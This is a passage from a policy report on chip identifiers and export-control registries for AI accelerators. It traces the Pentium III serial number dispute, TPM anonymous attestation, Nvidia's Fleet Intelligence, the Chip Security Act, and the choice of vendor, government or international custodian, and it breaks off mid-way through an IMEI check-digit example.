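Under Intel's first plan, users could turn the number off, but it came back on whenever the computer restarted. In late January, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the anti-junk-mail company Junkbusters and Privacy International called for a boycott of Intel products. Their parody of the "Intel Inside" logo read "Big Brother Inside", according to the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*. The Newtown Bee reported that an Arizona state representative planned a bill to ban the sale or manufacture of Pentium III chips in the state.

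Within days Intel changed the default to off. It would supply a small Windows program that turned the number off at every start unless the user had chosen otherwise. CNNMoney's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that EPIC and Junkbusters kept up their boycott. According to Computable, a Dutch trade paper, one of their reasons was that software makers and online shops could require the number, which would make the off switch little use to customers.

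A program could make the serial number unreadable by setting one bit inside the processor, and no program could clear that bit until the processor was reset. But every reset made the number readable again, so the utility had to set the bit before another program read the number.

Gladman worked out that when a PC started, the number was readable until Windows had loaded far enough to run the utility. Any installed program could have Windows run part of its code during that gap. Turning the number off in the BIOS, the software that runs before Windows loads, would have closed the gap, but Intel recommended that PC makers leave it on there, and few home users would have known how to change the setting.

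On 22 February the German magazine c't announced that its processor expert, Andreas Stiller, could use software to make the number readable again through the Pentium III's "deep sleep" power-saving mode, Computerworld New Zealand reported. Waking some PCs from this mode resets the processor. Intel conceded this, but replied that its utility checked every 15 seconds and would turn the number off again. A program would still have up to 15 seconds to read the number, which takes two instructions.

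In the document dated 3 March, Intel also told PC makers that c't had no working software that did this. A week later Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), a Canadian company that sold privacy software, published a demonstration, a small program that a web page could load. The program copied the serial number into a cookie (a file that websites store on a visitor's computer) while Intel's utility showed the number as off. The company had a product to promote, but it invited Pentium III owners to try the demonstration on their own machines.

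Intel could have avoided these races by making the number unreadable after a reset until the owner enabled it. Because it was readable by default, the protection depended on software that could fail or run too late.

### Complaints, a European study and the end of the number

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about the serial number, alleging unfair and deceptive trade practices. They asked it to halt Pentium III shipments immediately and to stop PC makers from shipping machines unless the number had been securely disabled, according to Tech Monitor. Intel replied that only the FTC could file a formal complaint, and that the agency had not done so. A later filing added Consumer Action and the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation as complainants, according to Computerworld New Zealand's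 *Pentium III serial number protest gains*.

In Europe the concern was partly about American spying. *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance* (Leprevost, 1999), a study for the European Parliament's technology assessment office, recommended that the Parliament's committees ask the NSA and FBI what part they had played in creating the number. Independent experts should then assess the risks, and the committees should, if appropriate, consider legal measures to keep such chips out of Europeans' computers. The study was a working document and did not represent the Parliament's view. Nvidia faced a similar suspicion in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

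In May 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor, later sold as the Pentium 4, would not have the serial number. Intel officially denied that pressure from privacy groups was the reason, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), although a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity". Another said that security companies had not taken the feature up. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

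Both explanations are probably right. Intel had told PC makers that it was getting only a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day about a flaw in the original Pentium in 1994. A company can tolerate that much criticism to keep a useful feature, but hardly anyone was using the serial number.

### What linkability means

Two records are linkable if someone who has both can tell that they concern the same device. Suppose a woman uses one PC to buy books under her own name, ask about an illness on a health forum under a pseudonym, and criticise her government under a different pseudonym. If all three websites store her processor's serial number, anyone who obtains their databases can match the entries and connect her real name, from the bookshop's entry, to the other two.

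In a column by Langa, EPIC warned that many sites would collect the serial numbers and that "the records of many different companies could be joined". Joining them would not require a central registry. Gladman was most worried about people who use pseudonyms to speak freely in countries that persecute them.

The matching works because the number never changes, is the same for every website, and can be read by any program. Leprevost contrasted it with an IP address, which internet providers normally changed from one session to the next. Marc Sokal of the software company Computer Associates, quoted in a collection by Cunningham, replied to the critics that cookies already gave all this information away. Advertising networks with cookies on many sites could indeed link visits too, but a user can delete a cookie, unlike a processor's serial number.

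### Which accelerators the objection fits

Most of the objection does not apply to accelerators that a company owns and runs in its own data centre, because the number reveals nothing about anyone's reading or health. The Newtown Bee noted that Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors. Sun sold mainly to businesses and universities, and its serial numbers attracted no comparable campaign. A company's remaining concern is commercial secrecy, which access rules can protect in the registry but not on the machine.

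Nvidia's UUID is linkable for the same reasons the Pentium III number was. It is permanent, ordinary programs can read it through the driver, and they all get the same value. A software supplier whose product runs in many data centres could collect UUIDs and notice when 500 GPUs moved from one customer to another. The two customers might regard that move as a trade secret, but an export investigator would find the information useful.

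How easily a UUID identifies a GPU's tenant depends on the length of the rental. A GPU that changes tenants every few hours keeps the same UUID, so it is hard to learn much about any one tenant from the UUID alone, much like a reassigned IP address. Someone would also need the cloud company's rental log to identify the tenant, which is a good reason to keep those logs out of the registry. A tenant who rents the same GPUs for a year is as recognisable as an owner. Two suppliers that know this tenant under different names could compare UUIDs and discover that they have the same customer. The cloud company could prevent this by showing each tenant a temporary identifier.

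The privacy objection applies in full to individual buyers. US export rules have covered one gaming card, the RTX 4090, since 2023, and a registry with a threshold well below the current limit would include more gaming cards. Its list of owners and sites would contain private people and their homes. A registry could track gaming cards only as far as the shop that sells them, but dealers could then buy cards one at a time and export them in bulk. A government list of individual owners would be justified only if many cards were exported this way.

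### A secret key in every PC

When Intel dropped the serial number, it said better technologies were coming from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group it belonged to. The group designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that PC makers add to a computer's motherboard.

Each TPM has its own device key, called the endorsement key, and usually a certificate from the manufacturer. The key answers Schneier's objection, because a website can verify a key but not a bare number. It also makes linking worse, because anyone who saw the same endorsement key twice would have proof that both visits came from one machine.

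The designers therefore did not let the TPM sign messages with its endorsement key. They introduced a go-between, the privacy certificate authority:

1. The TPM creates a new signing key for use with, say, one website.
2. The computer sends the public half of that key to the privacy authority, along with the endorsement certificate.
3. The authority checks that the certificate comes from a real manufacturer and that nobody has revoked it.
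4. The authority signs a certificate for the new key, and encrypts it so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can unlock it.
5. The TPM unlocks the certificate after checking that the new key is its own.
6. The computer shows the website the new key and its certificate. The website learns that a genuine TPM is present, but not which one.

The computer can repeat this with a fresh key for every website. The weak point is the authority, which sees both the endorsement key and every new key. If it shares its records with the websites, or somebody steals them, the visits can be linked again. The authority also has to be online whenever a computer needs a new key, which makes it harder to protect than one that can work offline.

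### Proving membership without a name

In *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004), Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard proposed a scheme in which the TPM obtains a credential once from an issuer, which may be its manufacturer. The TPM can then prove to any website that it has a valid credential without showing the credential itself or using a go-between.

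In a simplified version with small numbers, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 77, and the issuer has published the numbers 4, 9 and 16.

1. The TPM picks a secret, 7, and a random number, 3. It sends the issuer 4⁷ × 9³, which leaves 4. The random number keeps the issuer from working out the secret.
2. The issuer uses the endorsement key to check that the request comes from a genuine TPM. It picks a random number of its own, 1, and looks for a number whose square, times 4, times 9¹, leaves 16. The answer is 25. Finding it is easy for someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11. In the real scheme the number is hundreds of digits long and only the issuer knows its factors.
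3. The TPM adds the two random numbers to get 4. Its credential is now 25, and 25² × 4⁷ × 9⁴ leaves 16.
4. Before visiting a website, the computer disguises the credential. It multiplies 25 by 9, which leaves 71, and lowers the last exponent from 4 to 2 to compensate. The disguised credential is just as valid, because 71² × 4⁷ × 9² also leaves 16.
5. The website receives 71 and a proof that the sender knows exponents that make the equation work. The proof is similar to the Schnorr exchange in which a server checks a chip's secret key without seeing it, so the website learns neither the 7 nor the 2.

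On the next visit, the computer could multiply by 9 again and show 23. With numbers of realistic size, neither the website nor the issuer can tell that the two values come from the same credential, even if they compare records.

If TPMs were completely anonymous, someone who extracted one TPM's secret could copy it into thousands of fake devices, and all of them would pass as genuine. The scheme therefore makes each TPM send a pseudonym, calculated by raising a number called the base to the power of its secret and taking the remainder after division by another number. For example, with a base of 3 and division by 23, a TPM with secret 7 calculates 3⁷ = 2,187 and sends the remainder, 2. With a base of 4, it would send 8. If the secret 7 is published online, every website can calculate the matching pseudonym and reject it.

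A website that calculates its base from its own name gets the same pseudonym from a TPM on each visit and can notice if a pseudonym appears suspiciously often. Another website has a different base, so the two cannot match their visitors. If the base is random, even the same website cannot link two visits.

| Method | What the checker sees | Who can link two visits |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium III serial number | The same number every time | Anyone with both records |
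| Endorsement key, shown directly | The same key every time | Anyone with both records |
| Privacy certificate authority | A new key for each site or visit | The authority, or anyone with its records |
| Direct Anonymous Attestation, base from the site's name | One pseudonym per site | That site only |
| Direct Anonymous Attestation, random base | A new pseudonym every time | Nobody, unless the secret leaks |

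The operator of a registry for export enforcement must be able to tell when two signatures come from the same chip, which random bases would prevent. Rejecting leaked secrets would not help against smuggling either, because a smuggled chip's secret has not leaked. But the registry could use one fixed base and record each accelerator's pseudonym at the factory. Its operator could then identify every chip, while software suppliers and tenants using other bases would see unrelated pseudonyms.

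Treaty inspectors might want more anonymity. If an inspector sent one base to a whole data centre and received 5,000 different pseudonyms, at least 5,000 genuine accelerators must have replied, but the inspector would not learn which ones. With a new base on each visit, the inspector could not follow chips from one year to the next or notice that the operator had swapped 200 of them. Reusing the same base would expose the swap but also reveal how many chips had stayed. The two governments would have to choose between these options when writing the treaty. Nvidia's GPUs use ordinary certificates, so they would need firmware or hardware changes to do any of this.

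### Attestation against the owner's wishes

Anonymity did not settle the larger dispute over control. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in a widely read 2003 FAQ that trusted computing would shift power over a PC from its owner to software companies. If a file would open only on a machine that attested to running approved software, a word-processor company could make it very expensive for customers to switch to a rival. Governments or courts could also order software companies to make particular documents unreadable.

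Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a narrower criticism the same year. He welcomed most of the technology, including protected memory and encrypted storage, but objected to remote attestation because it treats the owner as a potential attacker. He proposed an "owner override", which would let owners make their computers attest to whatever they chose. A website could still learn that a virus had changed the software without the owner's knowledge, but it could not use attestation to dictate which browser the owner ran.

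Supporters of the TPM replied that it is a passive component that stores keys and responds to commands but cannot stop a program from running. Owners could also leave it turned off. David Safford of IBM argued in 2002 that the chip would be bad at enforcing media companies' rules because its designers had not tried to protect it from an owner with physical access.

Leaving the TPM off protects owners only as long as nothing important requires it to be on. The boycotters saw the same problem with Intel's off switch. Safford's point may reassure PC owners, but for a registry, the option to leave the TPM off is the same weakness as in the server processors.

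Schoen's override would make a registry useless, because an operator that had sold 200 GPUs could have its servers attest that the GPUs were still installed. A registry requires attestations that the owner cannot change, which is what Schoen objected to. Such attestations are easier to justify for a company that accepted conditions when it imported controlled chips than for someone who bought a home computer. They could also be limited to the chip's identity. Anderson's fears depended on a remote company learning which software a machine runs, and a registry does not need that information.

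### What survived

Microsoft has required a TPM for Windows 11 since 2021, and most new PCs have one. Windows uses it mainly to protect disk-encryption keys and sign-in credentials on the machine itself. The lock-in that Anderson predicted for office documents has not happened, but phones have come closer to it. An Android app can check with Google whether a phone is running approved software, and some banking apps do not work on phones that fail the check.

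Intel did not bring back the Pentium III number. *CPUID*, a copy of the instruction's manual entry, states that the Pentium 4 and later processors do not support it. In the 2010s the company nevertheless added a new number to its Xeon server processors, the Protected Processor Inventory Number. It has 64 bits and a lock that avoids the earlier mistakes:

1. After a reset, the number is unreadable.
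2. The server's owner can enable reading through a BIOS setting.
3. Inventory software with administrator-level access to the processor reads the number and stores it. Ordinary programs cannot.
4. The same software then turns reading off and sets a lock, which prevents anyone from turning it on again until the next reset.

AMD's server processors have a similar number. Linux can include it in reports of hardware faults so that a manufacturer can tell which processor failed. Neither number provoked a campaign like the one in 1999, probably because servers belong to companies and the number is off unless the owner enables it.

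An accelerator could hide its permanent identifier behind the same kind of lock and show ordinary programs a temporary identifier. This would stop tenants and software suppliers from linking machines, but a registry would need another way, such as a licence condition, to make an unwilling owner open the lock.

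## Vendor, government or independent body: who should hold the registry

An owner could keep such a lock closed and ignore the registry unless somebody makes refusal costly. Whether anybody can depends on the custodian, the body that runs the registry and controls access to it. It could be the chip's vendor, a government, or an independent body that companies or states set up for the job. Six questions help to compare them:

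1. How much of a chip's life does the custodian see?
2. Does it gain anything by hiding a mismatch, such as a chip registered in Johor that turns up in Shenzhen?
3. Can it legally demand data from other companies?
4. Will buyers in other countries report to it?
5. How could it misuse the records, and who would notice?
6. What happens to the records if it closes, loses interest or hands over the job?

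How much each of these matters depends on the registry's purpose. An export agency can put up with foreign buyers who dislike it as long as it can punish them for lying. A treaty registry fails if one of the main parties refuses to report to it.

### What Nvidia already collects

Nvidia has gone further than any other candidate, with a tool that it presented for another purpose. In December 2025 Nvidia described a monitoring service that would help data centres save energy and catch faults early. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this might make it a poor tool against smugglers. The service is now called Fleet Intelligence and costs nothing. According to Nvidia, it works like this:

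1. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server that contains GPUs.
2. The agent reads the state of the GPUs and of the server around them.
3. It sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
4. On newer GPUs it also collects a signed attestation, which Nvidia's servers check every day or when the operator asks.
5. The operator sees the results in an online inventory, grouped by location, and can download them as reports.

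The agent gathers far more than a registry needs. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), it collects each GPU's power use, temperature, workload and errors, the server's disk and network activity, and a list of the software running on it. Someone who saw a company's workload figures could tell when it was training a large model. Nvidia also runs its own cloud business, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so some of the companies sending it this data are its competitors.

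Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, have device keys, but Fleet Intelligence does not use them. An inventory of H200s, the model that BIS may now license for China, therefore consists of numbers that the operator's own software reports and that a dishonest operator could copy. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends, which is good for privacy but also makes an imitation easier to write.

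In late 2026 Nvidia began making the tool compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relying on a Bloomberg report, says that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

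On 30 November the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", or specialist AI cloud companies, outside the United States. Its stated aim was to help fight "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). At that point the system covered about 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the total. By Huang's count, the four largest cloud companies had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages by March 2025, 18 times the number covered. The high estimate of smuggled chips that Feldgoise cited is more than four times the number covered.

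Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia or its customers would verify the hardware. The Standard reports that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia does the verifying. If customers do it, a smuggler would prepare the evidence about its own chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses the software. According to TechRadar, Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail.

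### The case for the vendor

The best argument for making Nvidia the custodian of a registry of its own chips goes like this:

1. Nvidia has a record of every GPU it makes.
2. It can make customers report to it, because they want to buy more GPUs.
3. It would report missing GPUs honestly, because a smuggling scandal could cost it more than the sales were worth.

Nvidia's records are complete at the factory but soon become less so. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and the data centre, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said the people renting it were "not my customers". He also said that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked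 to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news coverage. Nvidia's sales records alone would make a poor registry if they miss its customers' affiliates.

Fleet Intelligence could fill part of this gap, but only where somebody installs it. A buyer in Shenzhen won't.

Nvidia has power over its customers. According to Tom's Hardware, it has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers to keep at least 51 percent of their computing services with customers outside China. It needed no court or new law to do either. However, the threat of losing future supplies works only on companies that plan to buy again, not on a shell company that places one order and disappears. A second-hand dealer may never have dealt with Nvidia at all. Huang told senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the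 tool.

Honest reporting is the weakest of the three steps. Nvidia has already been paid for a smuggled GPU, and the smuggling hurts the company only once somebody exposes it. Reporting the smuggling starts an investigation into Nvidia's own sale. The research group C4ADS has linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, Tom's Hardware reports. Huang had said that Nvidia counted every GPU Megaspeed deployed. By the time of the hearing, he was saying that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips but that recent press reports had raised new questions, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

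Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used her opening statement to accuse Huang of lying about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the law and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

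Whoever is right about that, the case against a vendor registry is that a company that earns money by trusting a customer may stop asking questions too soon. A standard based on what the company "believed" is easy to meet if it hasn't looked. Somebody who gains nothing from the sale therefore has to be able to check.

Separate vendor registries would also leave gaps and inconsistencies. AMD would need its own list, and Google, which runs many of its TPUs in its own data centres, would largely be registering its own property. Vendors also change their minds. Intel dropped the Pentium III serial number within a year and a half of announcing it, and Nvidia changed its definition of a GPU twice in a year. Neither company would have to maintain a registry that was no longer useful to its business.

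### A record that Commerce may keep

The Chip Security Act would allow the US government to build a registry but would not require it to. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

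The June text mainly requires checks on chips rather than records of them. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Secretary must require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion to China or another country of concern. The mechanism can be a regular on-site audit, a location check that times signals from a trusted server, or a regular confirmation by a US-based company that it still has all its chips, so it need not be built into the chip.

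The registry appears further down, in a list of enforcement powers. The Secretary of Commerce may, but need not, keep a record of exported AI chips with the location and current end user of each. The Secretary may also verify the chips' ownership and location, and demand the information needed to keep the record up to date. BIS, as part of the Commerce Department, would presumably do the work.

The two texts differ in ways that matter to a registry:

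| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of location and end user | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply data on request | Holders of an export licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |
| Deadline for security mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| Acceptable mechanisms | Must include location verification | Location checks, audits or confirmations by a trusted company |
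| Reports of possible diversion | Compulsory, when a licence holder has credible information | Optional for Commerce to require, when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be |

The wider power to demand data is a big improvement. Under the 2025 text, Commerce could have questioned only companies with some form of export authorisation. Under the June text, it could also question the distributor that stored the crates and the security firm that guarded them, if US law applies to them at all.

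The change to the reporting rule is more mixed. If a company must report only once it has "credible information," it has an incentive not to look. The June version removes that incentive because a report would be due whenever a check fails to confirm a chip's location, even if the company suspects nothing. But Commerce could decide not to require these reports, which were compulsory in the committee's March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

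Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory too, since it would help with enforcement now and with verifying a later treaty. The argument about enforcement is sound, but the record would lack half of what a treaty registry needs, because the June text excludes all chips inside the United States. It also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

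The bill does not define "end user". If a Thai data centre rents 5,000 GPUs to a Chinese company, Commerce could record either company as the end user. Recording the data centre would be simpler, because tenants change too often to track in a registry.

The Act is close to becoming law. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the final package with few changes, and that the last lawmaker whose consent they needed had given it the day before. Nobody had yet published the final text, so the record power could still change. Both chambers also had to pass the package, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

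### What the industry objects to

Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. That argument is harder for Nvidia to defend now that it promotes a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The objection still has some force, because nobody has shown that the tool works against a deceptive owner. But a registry doesn't require tracking, since Commerce could fill it from sales reports and yearly inventories.

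Vendors also worry that foreign customers will buy elsewhere if American chips come with American monitoring. Several provisions in the June text seem to respond to this concern. The bill does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs new hardware. The rules must take account of countries that restrict the export of data. If foreign chips without such mechanisms become common enough, the Secretary can waive any of the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. Rehman assumes that industry pressure also explains the longer deadlines.

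The third complaint is about secrecy. A government record of every exported accelerator would allow the bulk queries that the Semiconductor Industry Association fears. The June text extends the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act to the new provisions. Those rules keep the names of companies' customers from being published, but they don't limit how many entries an official can look up.

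### The case for a government registry

Supporters of a Commerce registry can argue that only a government can force every company in the chain to answer. Under the June text, breaking the rules would count as violating US export law, which can bring fines or prison. If BIS had demanded Gigabyte's sales record, the company would have risked much more by withholding the Malaysian buyer's name than it did when journalists asked.

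This power is weaker abroad. BIS can't search a warehouse in Johor without the Malaysian government's consent, and fines don't deter shell companies. But it can work back along the supply chain to a company with something to lose, such as a server maker that depends on American chips. BIS doesn't need to deter every company, as long as the ones it can deter are required to keep good records of their buyers.

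A government also sells no GPUs, so it has no revenue to protect by overlooking a mismatch, but it can have other reasons to overlook one. A registry that showed 50,000 chips missing in a friendly country would embarrass both that country and the agency that approved the exports. Warren alleged at the hearing that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and "reportedly muzzled investigators" looking into Megaspeed. She offered no proof in her opening statement, and a White House spokesman told Newsweek that the administration had been consistent in keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese shell companies. Whether or not her allegation is true, a department can easily ignore a mismatch if no one else can read the registry.

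Foreign buyers may worry more about BIS having their data than about whether BIS keeps it from the public. American intelligence agencies could learn a good deal about Saudi Arabia's or India's AI programme from a list of every accelerator in the country, with addresses. Even without such a list, Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip. Allied governments might accept a BIS-held registry if they could see the entries for their own territory, as Malaysia has asked to do.

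The word "may" is also a weakness, because a Commerce Secretary could legally decline to start the registry, and a later one could legally stop updating it. An abandoned registry loses value quickly, because every unrecorded sale leaves an entry that names the wrong company. Congress could reduce this risk by making the record compulsory and requiring an annual report on how many entries Commerce has confirmed.

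### An international registry, and why anyone would obey it

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international ledger of chip transfers. Ansari's comparison with nuclear material accountancy also points toward an international registry. An international body would be slower and weaker than BIS at export enforcement. It makes sense mainly for a treaty, because neither China nor the United States would ever rely on a list the other kept of its own chips.

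The argument for an independent body starts from neutrality, since rivals may accept from a third party what they would refuse from each other. But an international body hires its staff from its member states, and those states have intelligence services. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. By the end of that year the Security Council had replaced the inspection body with a new one. Intelligence services would be similarly tempted to use a chip registry.

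Supporters would add that an independent body has no sales or export policy to protect by hiding a mismatch. But its members pay its budget and can leave, so it may word its findings carefully to avoid losing them. North Korea, for example, expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later. If vendors funded the registry through a fee on each chip, it would have to avoid alienating them instead. The GSMA, the phone industry's trade association, keeps the corresponding list for handsets and also has to keep its members satisfied.

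The hardest step is getting companies and states to report at all, since an international body has no police. It would have to rely on outside sources of power to enforce reporting, and there are several possible ones.

National law is the most obvious way to enforce an independent body's registry. Each member state could make it illegal to sell, import or install an accelerator without registering it. The body would then depend on each state to prosecute its own companies, which works against smugglers but not against a state that is itself cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state that breaks its nuclear commitments to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But the United States and China can each veto sanctions, so this route would not work against the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty.

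Control of supply is more powerful. A state that stopped reporting could lose access to new accelerators, because so few factories make them. But the United States and its allies control most of those factories and the equipment in them. Beijing would see a penalty that only Washington can carry out as an export control with an international label. The penalty would also become less effective as SMIC makes more accelerators for Huawei. China could impose a similar penalty only by restricting goods it controls itself.

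The body could also make registration worthwhile. A registry of aircraft has worked this way since 2006. Under a treaty that both the United States and China have joined, a lender that registers its claim on an aircraft, identified by its serial number, takes priority over anyone who registers later or not at all. Banks therefore insist on registration, and airlines that want loans comply without inspectors having to pursue them.

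Many companies borrow money to buy accelerators, so the same incentive could work for chips. In the Shanghai case, the lender recorded a serial number because it wanted security for 96 million yuan. If registration decided who got the rack in a bankruptcy, lenders everywhere would have reason to ask for it and to check the rack's history before lending. A Chinese lender could still accept a smuggled rack as collateral and record it in China's own registry, but the smuggler's customers would find it harder to borrow abroad or to sell the rack outside China.

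Easier trade is another possible reward. Both versions of the Chip Security Act would have Commerce consider looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. A buyer in the Gulf could then get its GPUs faster by agreeing to register them. This would appeal to countries that want American chips and can obtain them legally, including most of the countries smugglers work through.

### Comparing the three

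| Question | Vendor | Commerce Department | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its own chips, best at the factory | All vendors' exported data-centre chips, but none inside the US | Whatever members declare |
| Gain from hiding a mismatch | Sales, and protection from blame | Avoiding political or diplomatic embarrassment | Keeping its members and budget |
| Power to demand data | Contracts and the threat to stop selling | Fines and prosecution, where US law reaches | None of its own |
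| Acceptance abroad | Mixed | Likely from some allies, not from China | Best, if rivals agree to create it |
| Likely misuse | Learning about customers and competitors | Intelligence on foreign data centres | Leaks to member states |
| Survival | Until the company loses interest | Until a Secretary stops it | As long as the treaty lasts |

For export enforcement, Commerce is the best single custodian. It is the only one of the three that can demand records from every vendor and punish false answers, and it has less reason than Nvidia to overlook a missing chip. For a treaty, neither Nvidia nor Commerce could run the registry alone.

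### Splitting the job

Responsibility for a registry could be split. The vendor could issue the identities, a second body could hold the list, and a third could audit both. In the United States, Nvidia and AMD could certify each chip's device key at the factory, the Commerce Department could hold the list, and an auditor outside the department could check it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be a natural choice for auditor.

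Suppose that Nvidia certifies 10,000 packages in a month and sends the list to Commerce and the auditor at the same time. Anyone who wanted to make 50 of them disappear would face one of these obstacles:

- An Nvidia employee could leave the 50 off the list before sending it. When a server maker reported installing them, Commerce would see 50 genuine GPUs with no entry.
- A Commerce official could delete the 50 entries later. The auditor's copy would then have 50 more entries than the official list.
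- A corrupt auditor could ignore a difference between the lists but could not remove it, and the next auditor would find it. Changing auditors every few years would make this more likely.

The arrangement would still not detect an unreported sale. If a Malaysian buyer sends a rack to Shanghai without telling anyone, the lists will all contain the same error. Splitting the job protects the records from the people who keep them, but only a check on the chips themselves can show that the records are accurate.

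Dividing the registry among Nvidia, Commerce and an auditor limits misuse, because each can work with less information. Nvidia would need to know which keys it had certified but not where the chips went after their first sale. Commerce would need owners and sites but not the temperature readings and workload figures that Fleet Intelligence collects. The auditor could test a random sample of chips and see full entries only for those.

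The June text has parts of such a design but no independent audit of the record. A US-based cloud company can meet the security requirement by regularly confirming that it still has all of its chips, provided the Secretary is satisfied that it keeps them under secure control, including during repairs and disposal. This is a sensible saving for a large American company with its own data centre in Finland, which would have a lot to lose by smuggling. But the company would hold the chips and also be the only source of data about them. The auditor could check that data with an occasional unannounced visit, which would cost little by comparison.

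A government can also own the registry's records while a contractor runs it. A private company in Dublin operates the aircraft registry, but the UN's civil aviation agency supervises it and owns the database. If the operator performs badly or goes bankrupt, another can take over the same records. Commerce could hire a contractor on similar terms. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence offers no such protection, because Nvidia owns the service and servers and sets the terms of use.

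Commerce could make the registry easier to hand to a treaty body later by recording identifiers in a standard format and asking vendors to store each chip's public key from the start. It could also publish cryptographic commitments to the list, so that a future inspector could tell whether anyone had changed the early entries.

A treaty registry would have to be run differently, because neither side would let the other's agency hold its list. Under their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, states keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check those accounts against what they find. The United States and China could likewise each keep a registry of the accelerators on their territory, and give a joint body digests of the registry and the right to inspect a sample of the chips.

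The joint body would hold very little data worth stealing, which makes it easier to accept and to staff. But it would struggle to catch a state that left a whole data centre off its list, because it would randomly sample only declared chips. Finding the undeclared ones would require records outside the cheating state's control. TSMC has such records for the chips it makes, but SMIC's records are inside China, and the United States would have to decide whether to sign an agreement without them.

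## Phone IMEI databases and what a device blocklist can do

The GSMA already runs an international registry of phones, with roughly the powers that an independent chip body would have. It can set rules for companies that join but has no authority over others. Its central list contains phones that networks should refuse, mostly because someone has reported them lost or stolen. The list identifies each phone by its International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number that every phone sends to the network.

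### Fifteen digits

The first eight digits of an IMEI are the type allocation code, which identifies the model. The next six are a serial number, and the last is a check digit. GSMA issues type allocation codes to brand owners and manufacturers worldwide through organisations it calls reporting bodies, according to its *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026). Each manufacturer then numbers its own phones. Six digits are enough for a million phones, so a best-selling model needs several codes.

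The check digit catches copying mistakes, for example when a customer reads out the number of a stolen phone to an operator's help desk, as 3GPP's *International Mobile Station Equipment Identity, Software Version Number and Permanent Equipment Identifier* explains. (3GPP is the body that writes the standards for mobile networks.) Suppose that a model has the invented code 35918206 and one phone has the serial number 047315. The calculation, known as the Luhn formula, goes like this:

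1. Write out the 14 digits: 3 5 9 1 8 2 0 6 0 4 7 3 1 5.
2. Double every second digit, starting with the 5. This gives 10, 2, 4, 12, 8, 6 and 10.
3. Where the result has two digits, add them together. The list becomes 1, 2, 4, 3, 8, 6 and 1, which adds up to 25.
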